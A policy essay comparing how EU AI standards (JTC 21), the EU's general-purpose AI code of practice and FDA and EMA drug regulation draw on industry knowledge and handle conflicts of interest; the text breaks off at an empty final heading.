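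The Ombudsman's decision cleared the Commission of failing in its duties. She did not endorse the claim that transparency would drive experts away from JTC 21, and she would hardly have suggested more openness if she had expected that. Her suggestions aren't binding, but the EU may soon change the law. According to Adach, the new standardisation regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 includes transparency and inclusivity requirements.

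### A smaller group finishes the drafts

By late 2025 JTC 21 was so far behind that its parent bodies intervened. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told it to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the working groups would receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to the usual public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, JTC 21 could publish the standard without a formal vote. It would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

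To save time, most committee members, company engineers and trade unionists alike, commented on these six drafts instead of writing them. Commenters have less influence over the general approach, and here even a good comment might come too late. For example, someone at a university might discover during the enquiry that a useless program could pass the face-matching test. If the national bodies approved the draft anyway, JTC 21 could publish the faulty test and correct it a year or two later. Companies might rely on it in the meantime, unless the Commission noticed the fault and refused to publish the reference.

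Small groups write faster, and if only a handful of people ever wrote the drafts, the change may have been smaller than it looked. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. But according to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC's announcement didn't include the names and employers of the people in the small group, which would help outsiders judge that warning.

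### One standard in force, and later deadlines

JTC 21 has completed one standard that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect for the Act on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference. ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and ANEC believes the standard will strengthen protection against unsafe and unfair AI.

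EN 18286 is a management standard, as Article 17 requires, so a company can follow it without meeting a particular error rate. JTC 21 has not finished the standards that need more inside knowledge. In July 2026 it was still working on bias, dataset quality and how to evaluate computer vision systems, according to the Luxembourg government's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). The committee had published 18 standards and other documents and had 35 in development.

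Several important drafts, including the one on risk management, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC had wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026, but the online catalogue iTeh Standards lists planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). The logging draft entered the enquiry more than 15 months after the due date listed in the catalogue.

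The EU decided not to apply the rules for high-risk systems before companies had the standards. The rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before that deadline. In a recital, the EU gave the delay in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The law firm Arthur Cox put the extension at up to two years in *EU AI Act* (2026).

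The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 explains part of the delay, but nobody has shown how much of the delay comes from having developers on the committee. JTC 21 was also trying to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which no committee had done under EU law before. A committee without developers would have faced the same problem with fewer people who could judge whether a proposed test was feasible.

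### Providers decide in the meantime

The AI Act's high-risk requirements have been postponed, so they don't yet oblige the maker of a hiring tool to test it for bias. Anti-discrimination laws still apply, but they rarely specify which test to run or what result is good enough. The company can choose the test, the passing threshold and the groups of applicants it compares.

The same thing could happen after the rules take effect if the relevant standard still isn't ready. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act would require it to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the provider would have to decide what "acceptable" means, record its reasons and declare that its product complies. An authority could later disagree, and the provider couldn't rely on a presumption of conformity. That uncertainty is easier to handle for a large company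 with its own lawyers than for a small one, which would have gained most from a standard that specified what to do.

The Commission has other ways to fill the gap. In February 2026 it said it might issue guidance. It was not planning to write common specifications, but would reconsider if JTC 21 delivered inadequate standards. If it did write them, it would need much of the knowledge JTC 21 needs, including error rates that only providers have for systems in use.

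The longer the gap lasts, the more likely the companies' answers are to become permanent. Just Security warned that courts may come to rely on companies' internal documents, and companies also bring those documents to a working group that starts without a draft. By the time JTC 21 finishes its standard on bias, the maker of a hiring tool may have used its own limit on bias for years and be able to show that customers accepted it and that a stricter one would be expensive. In a working group, a trade unionist or a rival could have challenged that limit before the company used it on any applicants.

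## The EU's code for general-purpose AI: independent experts draft and developers comment

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. For these models, the Act relies at first on a code of practice rather than on standards from JTC 21. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Developers could comment on the drafts and talk to the experts, but they could not write the text or vote on it.

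The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others have to show this another way. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity. The experts described the code as a bridge until harmonised standards exist.

Most of the disputes below concern models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce any large-scale risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

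### Choosing the drafters

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, advertised for chairs and vice-chairs in the summer of 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) asked for expertise, experience of running similar processes, and independence. Candidates could have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interests. The AI Office said it might publish appointees' declarations.

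The EU's AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, those responsible for the safety chapter said they had experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The independence rule therefore excluded people with a current stake but allowed some who had worked in industry before.

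The chairs were unpaid, and the job took time every week for about eight months. This probably favoured people whose universities or research institutes would keep paying them.

### Comments and provider workshops

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included developers, firms that build on their models, campaigners, publishers and academics. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and participants could comment on each in writing or at online meetings. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

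The AI Office also invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, before the first draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs asked the questions, and nobody was allowed to reveal later who had said what. The AI Office promised to send minutes to all the other participants.

Drafters can learn things in a workshop that they would not learn from a written comment, because they choose the questions. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) lists open questions after many of its provisions, including how to tell whether an evaluation is thorough enough, who counts as a suitable outside tester, and how a developer can monitor a model that anyone can download. An independent evaluator could have helped answer the first two, but the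 third also needed someone who had released such a model.

The experts received 354 written responses to the first draft, which were due by 28 November, and published the second draft three weeks later, on 19 December. At half an hour per response, one person would have needed 177 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them all. The experts also had to rewrite the code in those three weeks. They must have divided up the reading or relied on summaries. If they relied on summaries, whoever wrote them had some influence over what the experts learned.

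### What changed between drafts

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) explained many of their changes in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and often reported which objections had prompted them. Readers can therefore trace some provisions from the first draft to the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

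| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Required | Required in certain cases, unless the developer justifies an exception | Required, with two exemptions |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six | Five | Four |
| Near misses | Must report | Encouraged to report | No general duty to report |
| Risk report to the AI Office | Before release | By release | By release |

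**Outside testing.** Developers objected that there were few qualified outside testers, that outside testing could turn into a system of official approval, and that it might be unnecessary and onerous. Some respondents wanted the commitment to be voluntary, while others wanted stricter rules. The second draft let developers explain why they could not arrange a test. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the third draft made it harder for developers to exempt themselves, but the code had otherwise become considerably weaker. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry bodies still called the requirement "burdensome".

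The final text excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified tester, but only if it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. This addresses a practical problem, since the drafters had noted in the first draft that the testing industry was immature. It is also a good way to handle an interested party's claim. A developer might exaggerate the shortage of testers, but the drafters did not have to decide whether to believe it, because a public call would show whether testers were available.

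The other exemption covers a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. A new test of a nearly identical model may reveal little, but the developer makes the comparison, so it could skip the outside test that would have shown that the models differ.

The first draft of the code listed six risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft removed very little, since it only merged automated research into loss of control. The third made a more substantial change by moving discrimination to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had both asked for discrimination to be removed, in identical wording.

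One legal argument for the change is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a simple hiring program can discriminate as much as a frontier model. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights and a model's reach, and a bias in one popular model could affect applicants to thousands of employers. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes a complaint by eight current and former members of the European Parliament that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act.

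The change weakened a duty, but the record does not show whether the experts accepted the legal argument or gave in to pressure. Either way, they did not need the companies' private knowledge to decide, because lawyers and discrimination researchers could have argued both sides.

**Serious incidents.** The first draft required developers to report near misses as well as actual incidents. The experts then noticed that one part of the draft mentioned near misses and another did not. They resolved the inconsistency by making near-miss reports optional, though they could equally have made them compulsory throughout. They may have chosen the weaker version because the Act requires reports only of serious incidents, but they did not give that reason or say that developers had asked for the change. Making these reports optional is a considerable loss, because often only the developer knows about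 a near miss.

Other reporting duties became stricter. The second draft focused reporting on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and left out violations of fundamental rights. The final text includes those violations and sets deadlines in place of a general duty to avoid undue delay. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report a violation of fundamental rights.

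**Risk reports.** Developers worried that sending the AI Office a report before release would imply that they needed its approval. The experts responded by making the report due at release, which prevented a possible misunderstanding of the law but left the AI Office no time to read the report beforehand. The experts could instead have kept the earlier date and stated that the AI Office had no power to block a release on the basis of the report.

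**Estimates of computing power.** Developers must estimate how much computing power a training run will use, so that the AI Office knows when a model is likely to cross the threshold for systemic risk. When developers pointed out that there was no clear standard for these estimates, the experts agreed and told them to follow best practice or official guidance where it exists. But the experts rejected the complaint that estimating was an extra burden, because no company is likely to begin such an expensive run without knowing roughly what it will need. The experts had no developer among them, but they could still judge which objection was sound.

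In the same provision, the experts let developers stay silent about models they reasonably expect never to offer in the EU. They explained, correctly, that some models are only experiments or for internal use. But the exemption also means the AI Office may not learn about a powerful model that a company keeps for itself.

Developers fought hardest over copyright. Someone at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to" the resistance over copyright. The second draft required developers to prohibit uses of their models that infringe copyright. The third required them to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Developers know best whether a filter can catch such output, but how much effort they owe authors is a question of law and values.

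### The complaint of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in an April 2025 investigation that large technology companies had "structural advantages". The reported list of invitees to the developers' workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the general meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered, and they could not unmute themselves. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one attendee said the AI Office told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Several sources also said that the other participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops.

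The Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This is hard to accept, since the Commission's own announcements describe workshops only for developers. The Commission could have defended the workshops more convincingly by saying that the drafters needed information from the companies that had to follow the code. Google also complained to the Commission, in January 2025, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. They did, but thirty people who can talk to the chairs may have more influence than a thousand in a muted online meeting.

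Access may have become more unequal towards the end. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and a look at the latest text, which it did not give others.

Another complaint was about the consultants who helped run the process. They collected questions and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised comments. The lead firm, Wavestone, had been helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another consultant, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not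 automatically a conflict of interest. But requiring drafters to be independent does less good if people with ties to the companies decide which comments the drafters notice. Publishing the comments alongside the summaries would have been simple.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026.

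Meta refused to sign the code, though it remained subject to the AI Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports.

Developers had no vote on the text, but their right to refuse to sign gave them some power over it, because a code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta's chief lobbyist warned early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. Shortly before publication, the Commission planned a workshop to persuade companies of the benefits of signing (Euronews, 2025). One campaigner thought the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign". A compulsory standard would not give each company this bargaining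 power.

### Enforcement and the dispute over energy data

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office uses the code to judge whether signatories comply, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories that is supposed to keep their interpretations consistent. Developers send the Office their full risk reports in confidence, so outsiders can see little of how strictly it applies the code.

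One of the code's exemptions may conflict with the Act. The Act requires developers to record how much energy a model uses, but the code's documentation form makes allowances for missing data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that this breaks the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). A developer that rents its computers may well lack the figures, but if the code excuses their absence, the developer has little reason to demand them from the computers' owner.

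### The scientific panel

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which helps develop methods for testing general-purpose models and advises the AI Office on which ones pose systemic risk. Article 68 requires the panel's members to be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and their declarations of interests must be public, whereas the AI Office only said that it might publish those of the code's chairs.

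The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then investigate the model or classify it as a systemic-risk model.

The panel cannot order a company to hand anything over, but it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if it gives good reasons and needs the information for its work. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself when the company's documents are not enough or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint panel members to do the testing, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

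These powers can give independent experts facts that the code's drafters could request but not require. The panel still has to know enough to justify a request, which is difficult if the evidence is a failed test known only inside the company. The Commission also needs people who can interpret what it receives. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments currently struggle to pay for this technical expertise.

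### Compared with giving developers a seat

The independent experts finished the code in just over nine months, while JTC 21 needed more than three years from the Commission's first request to complete its first standard for the AI Act. The composition of the groups cannot explain the whole difference, because the subjects were different and the Act set a deadline for the code. But the experts could settle disagreements themselves, without first persuading the companies or a majority of national bodies.

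The experts obtained knowledge that developers are happy to volunteer, such as the shortage of testers and the lack of a standard for estimating computing power. The code contains much less of the knowledge needed to set numerical limits. In the first draft, the experts asked what levels of severity developers should use for dangerous capabilities, and whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming". In the final text, each developer defines its own levels and justifies them to the AI Office. In the imagined clause on hacking exercises, the developer would have chosen the limit of 20. Excluding developers from the drafting thus left them to make one of the decisions where their interest matters most.

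Letting developers help draft the code might not have produced a better number, because companies would have had to reveal their unreleased models' scores in front of their rivals, and the experts would still have needed a way to check those scores. The third draft also dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators, such as a 30-day limit for giving outside researchers access to a released model. An independent expert could have chosen that limit without secret information.

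In JTC 21, when a developer calls a test impractical, a trade unionist or a rival in the same working group can ask for evidence. The code's process partly lost this check, because its workshops included rival developers but no campaigners or independent evaluators. If those groups did not receive the minutes either, they could not answer the developers' arguments, and a claim that suited every developer might have gone unchallenged. The AI Office could have avoided this by sending out the minutes it had promised, which did not have to name speakers.

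## Medicines: the company must hand over its data and the regulator decides

The experts who drafted the EU's code could ask developers for facts but not demand them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in a much stronger position, because no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the agency has approved it. The company designs and pays for the trials, and it usually knows more about the drug than anyone else. But the FDA decides whether the drug is good enough, and the company can't win approval by withholding data.

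### How the FDA gets the facts

Suppose a company has a pill that may help people with alcohol dependence. Before testing it on people in the US, the company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Many companies ask for a meeting before submitting these, to find out what the agency will want to see.

The FDA therefore knows about a trial before anyone knows its result. Dye pointed out that a company can hide a bad result when nobody knows whether it ran the test. This rule makes that difficult. A company can start a trial abroad without the FDA's permission, but it must report the trial when it applies for approval.

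If the early trials go well, the company and the FDA meet again to plan the large trials on which approval will depend. They discuss how many patients to enrol, what to compare the pill with, and which endpoint, or measure of success, to use. The company might prefer the average number of drinks per week, while the FDA might prefer the share of patients who stop drinking heavily. The company can ask for a written agreement on the design. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can go back on that agreement only if it finds a substantial scientific problem that bears on safety or effectiveness.

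They settle the endpoint in advance because chance produces false successes. If a useless pill has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and the company tries ten unrelated measures, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will suggest the pill works. If the company could choose its endpoint afterwards, it would choose that one.

The full application covers the drug's chemistry, its manufacture and every trial. For the main trials it includes a record for each patient, so FDA statisticians can redo the company's analysis. In a hypothetical trial, 500 people start taking a pill and 500 start taking a placebo. Side effects lead 100 people to give up the pill, and only 20 give up the placebo. The company reports that 60 per cent of those who finished the pill recovered, against 50 per cent of those who finished the placebo. A reviewer who saw only those percentages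 would think the pill worked. But 60 per cent of 400 and 50 per cent of 480 are both 240 people, so 48 per cent of those who started each treatment finished it and recovered.

Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals that ran the trial and compare the company's data with the patients' medical records. The hospitals keep those records, so a company that invented a recovery would risk being caught. Lying to the FDA is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the agency can stop reviewing a company's applications until it knows which data it can trust. In 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, as part of a $500 million settlement.

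These checks can fail. In May 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants, without knowing that some of the manufacturer's data from tests on mice had been manipulated. The manufacturer had known since March but didn't tell the agency until about a month after the approval. The FDA kept the treatment on the market because it still trusted the results in children, and it did not punish the company.

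FDA staff also have to keep their distance from the companies they regulate. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024), Lurie, a former FDA official who now runs a consumer group, criticised the agency for preparing a joint briefing document with Biogen on its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The document was for a committee of outside advisers, who meet partly because the FDA and the company may interpret the data differently. A congressional investigation found that the FDA had also given Biogen the draft text of the FDA's review. The advisers still found the evidence unconvincing, but the FDA approved the drug in 2021.

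### Rules that companies help to draft

Drug companies do help to write many of the technical rules that the FDA applies. They do it through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the US founded in 1990 so that companies would not have to repeat tests for each market. Regulators from other countries have since joined. ICH writes a guideline in five steps:

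1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry associations drafts a technical document.
2. All the members involved, including the industry associations, confirm that they agree on it. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
3. The regulators publish the draft for comment in their own countries. The working group revises it, with a regulator's expert in charge, and the regulators' experts sign off the result.
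4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

One ICH guideline limits impurities that can damage DNA, usually to 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for life. A company's chemists know which impurities their process leaves behind and how hard each is to remove, so a committee without them could easily set a limit that no factory could meet. But the limit also depends on how much extra risk of cancer is acceptable, which ICH put at one case in 100,000 people over a lifetime. That acceptable risk can't be worked out from chemistry, and public authorities make the final decision on the guideline.

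Industry can still influence the result before the regulators vote. For long-term toxicity studies in dogs and other non-rodents, the FDA had generally wanted twelve months and Europe had accepted six. ICH settled on nine months after its experts reviewed past studies and concluded that this would usually be enough. The sociologist John Abraham, who studied ICH's work on toxicology, argued that ICH had relaxed safety testing to speed up drug development. Patients bear the risk if a shorter study misses something, but they have no seat comparable to the industry's.

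Regulators in ICH are much better able to check industry's claims than the national bodies that vote on JTC 21's standards. The regulators employ toxicologists and statisticians and have read thousands of confidential applications from competing companies. If an industry expert says no factory can meet a limit, the regulators may already know of one that does.

### Do advisers with company ties vote differently?

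For difficult decisions, the FDA can consult a committee of outside experts, but it isn't bound by their advice. Many of the best-qualified people have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the FDA can bar a member with a financial conflict from taking part. It can also grant a waiver to let the member take part if, for instance, it needs their expertise badly enough.

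Recusal can leave a gap in the committee's knowledge. In 2005 no cardiologist took part in an FDA meeting about whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest (Lurie and colleagues, 2006, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*). The committee recommended approval. A few weeks later, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and two colleagues reanalysed trial figures that the FDA had published for the meeting. They found that patients on the drug had more than twice the risk of death, heart attack or stroke. The manufacturer later abandoned the drug. Nobody can know whether a cardiologist at the meeting would have noticed the danger, but the case shows how publishing the data can make up for a missing expert.

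Lurie and colleagues examined whether members with conflicts changed the committees' advice. They read the transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict, but the FDA rarely recused anyone. At 76 meetings, the researchers could analyse a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, and they recounted these votes without the conflicted members. The recount was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but it never changed the overall verdict.

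Lurie and colleagues also compared individuals who voted at the same meeting. People with any conflict of interest were 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug, and those with ties to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely. This is surprising because a competitor would normally want the drug to fail. They suggest that people who work with industry may be more sympathetic to it. They found no clear effect of ties to the drug's own manufacturer, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that comparison.

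The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that FDA supporters took the study as proof that the agency's conflict rules worked. But in February 2005, just after the study period, a committee voted on whether three painkillers were too dangerous to stay on the market. Consultants to the manufacturers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three.

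*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) had a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It was large enough to separate members with ties only to the drug's manufacturer from those who also had ties to its competitors. Compared with members without ties, those with ties only to the manufacturer had 1.49 times the odds of voting for its drug, and those who sat on an advisory board for the manufacturer alone had almost five times the odds. Members who also had ties to competitors did not differ significantly from members without ties. So if 60 per cent of members without ties voted for a drug, about 69 per cent of those with ties only to its manufacturer would vote for it, and 88 per cent of those who sat only on the manufacturer's advisory board.

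Someone who works for several rivals has less reason to favour any one of them, which may explain the difference. But companies also tend to invite advisers who already like their drugs, so the payments may not have changed anyone's mind. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with a conflict under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with a conflict under a broader definition were less likely to do so. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, were more strongly linked to their votes than conflicts were.

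All these studies cover only people whom the FDA allowed to vote. Lurie pointed out in his testimony that the agency recuses more members than it grants waivers to, and that the recused members may well have had worse conflicts. He compared studying only the remaining votes to judging a sieve by what slipped through. The weak average effect therefore doesn't mean that the FDA could safely stop screening its advisers.

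### Limits on waivers and empty seats

In 2007 Congress capped the rate at which the FDA could grant waivers, and the cap fell each year to three-quarters of its 2007 level by 2012. The law also required a waiver to give the committee "essential expertise". GAO cites two studies that found waivers became rarer, and their authors linked the decrease since late 2008 to this law.

The FDA had trouble filling its committees. RPM Report's *Conflict Over Conflicts* called recruitment a persistent challenge, especially since the stricter rules. Vacancies reached 24 per cent in the 2012 fiscal year, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. Congress then removed the cap, and a year later vacancies had fallen to 14 per cent, the lowest on record. Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* reported that the drug committees were still short of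 members.

The cap may not have been what kept experts out. Vacancies rose to 28 per cent by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, with no cap in force, according to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. The FDA contacted 762 people about serving at particular meetings that year. Potential conflicts kept 49 of them from serving, and 264 did not serve for other reasons, which Lurie says are mainly scheduling problems. The figure of 49 is probably an underestimate, because the FDA may never have called some experts with obvious conflicts, but scheduling problems clearly kept away far more advisers than the conflict rules did.

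Those rules affect some fields more than others. GAO counted invitations to meetings of 17 drug committees between June 2018 and September 2024. The cancer committee accounted for about a quarter of the invitations but nearly half of both the recusals and the waivers. Cancer specialists often run company-funded trials, so it is hard to find one who knows a new treatment well and has no connection with its maker or a rival.

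### The FDA removes company employees

In April 2025 the FDA announced that, where the law allowed, it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its committees. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said their membership suggested a "cozy relationship". Company employees could still attend and present their views. The FDA allowed for rare exceptions when only a company employee had the necessary scientific expertise.

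The change probably removed little knowledge or influence. Drug committees typically had one nonvoting industry representative, and the company whose drug was under review would still present its case. Some representatives may also have to stay. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, says people have interpreted a 1997 law to require an industry representative on newly created committees.

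A much larger change followed in 2025. The FDA held 14 committee meetings, down from 38 in 2024, and meetings about drugs fell by 72 per cent, according to an article excerpted in the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* counts only seven meetings, probably because it covers fewer committees. The FDA went against the committee's vote in 43 per cent of those cases (only three decisions), compared with 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024.

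In BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, the consultant Kristina Capiak linked the decline partly to the stricter approach to conflicts of interest. But losing a non-voting member doesn't prevent a committee from meeting, and the FDA had been consulting its committees less for years. The committees considered 55 per cent of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2021, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*.

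The FDA also began using "expert panels", which it says are not subject to the law on advisory committees. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reports that two legal and medical scholars think the panels may break that law. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* describes a panel on hormone replacement therapy that Makary filled with people who shared his views. The public had no chance to study the materials or comment on them. An agency can keep industry employees off a panel and still hear only one side.

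The FDA promised to give patients a bigger role, but some patient representatives have indirect ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11 per cent, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. Representatives often didn't disclose their links to these groups at the meeting. The study didn't test whether the ties affected anyone's vote.

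### An expert who worked on a rival drug

An expert's conflict of interest can also hurt the company seeking approval. The French company D & A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, in the EU. After the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave a negative opinion, the company asked for a re-examination, and the EMA convened a group of experts. One of them was leading a trial of AD 04, another company's treatment for alcohol dependence. The EMA's opinion was negative again, and the European Commission refused authorisation in 2020.

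A lower EU court upheld the refusal. It reasoned that the drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop. It added that the group had reached its opinion collectively, and that D & A Pharma had not shown that the expert swayed anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reasoning and annulled the refusal in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). It held that the drugs could compete, because a doctor might switch a patient from one to the other. The group's discussions were confidential, so D & A Pharma could not have proved what the expert said. The company only had to show a legitimate doubt about the group's impartiality. The court also found that the EMA should have consulted its standing advisory group on psychiatry.

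The EMA's policy let the lead investigator of a drug trial join the discussion of that drug, but not the final deliberation or the vote. The court ruled that someone working on a rival product should not take part even in the discussion. A person who can speak in a small group but not vote may still keep most of their influence and usefulness.

The court accepted that the EMA has to balance impartiality against its need for the best scientific advice. But the agency can't admit people with rival interests just to have more experts to choose from. According to a legal commentary published by Lexis+, this will probably cause difficulties for rare diseases, where few people are well qualified and most of them work with drug companies. A ruling from the year before reduces the problem. Agence Europe's *Court finds a university hospital cannot be considered a ‘pharmaceutical undertaking’* reports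 that the court decided experts employed by university hospitals can take part in the EMA's work.

### Industry pays for the reviewers

Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's reviewing through fees. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, when the agency took about two years to review a typical new drug and patients, especially people with AIDS, were demanding faster decisions. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and cut the usual review to about a year. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application with new clinical data. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and an even larger share of the EMA's budget.

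Critics say that an agency funded by industry will hesitate to disappoint it. Defenders reply that a company owes the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, which is a good answer to the suspicion that companies buy approvals. But the law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how fast it will work and what help it will give applicants. It also consults patient groups, but they don't pay fees. Companies therefore have some influence over the conditions in which reviewers work.

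Those conditions may affect safety. Carpenter, the political scientist who asked for stronger proof of capture, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff said the data contained errors, and Carpenter's group corrected them and still found a link. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or the riskiest drugs may have taken the longest to review.

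Taxpayers could fund the reviews instead, which would remove this source of influence if Congress replaced all the money. If it didn't, the FDA would have fewer statisticians to redo the companies' analyses and would have to accept more of their claims without checking them.

### What carries over to AI

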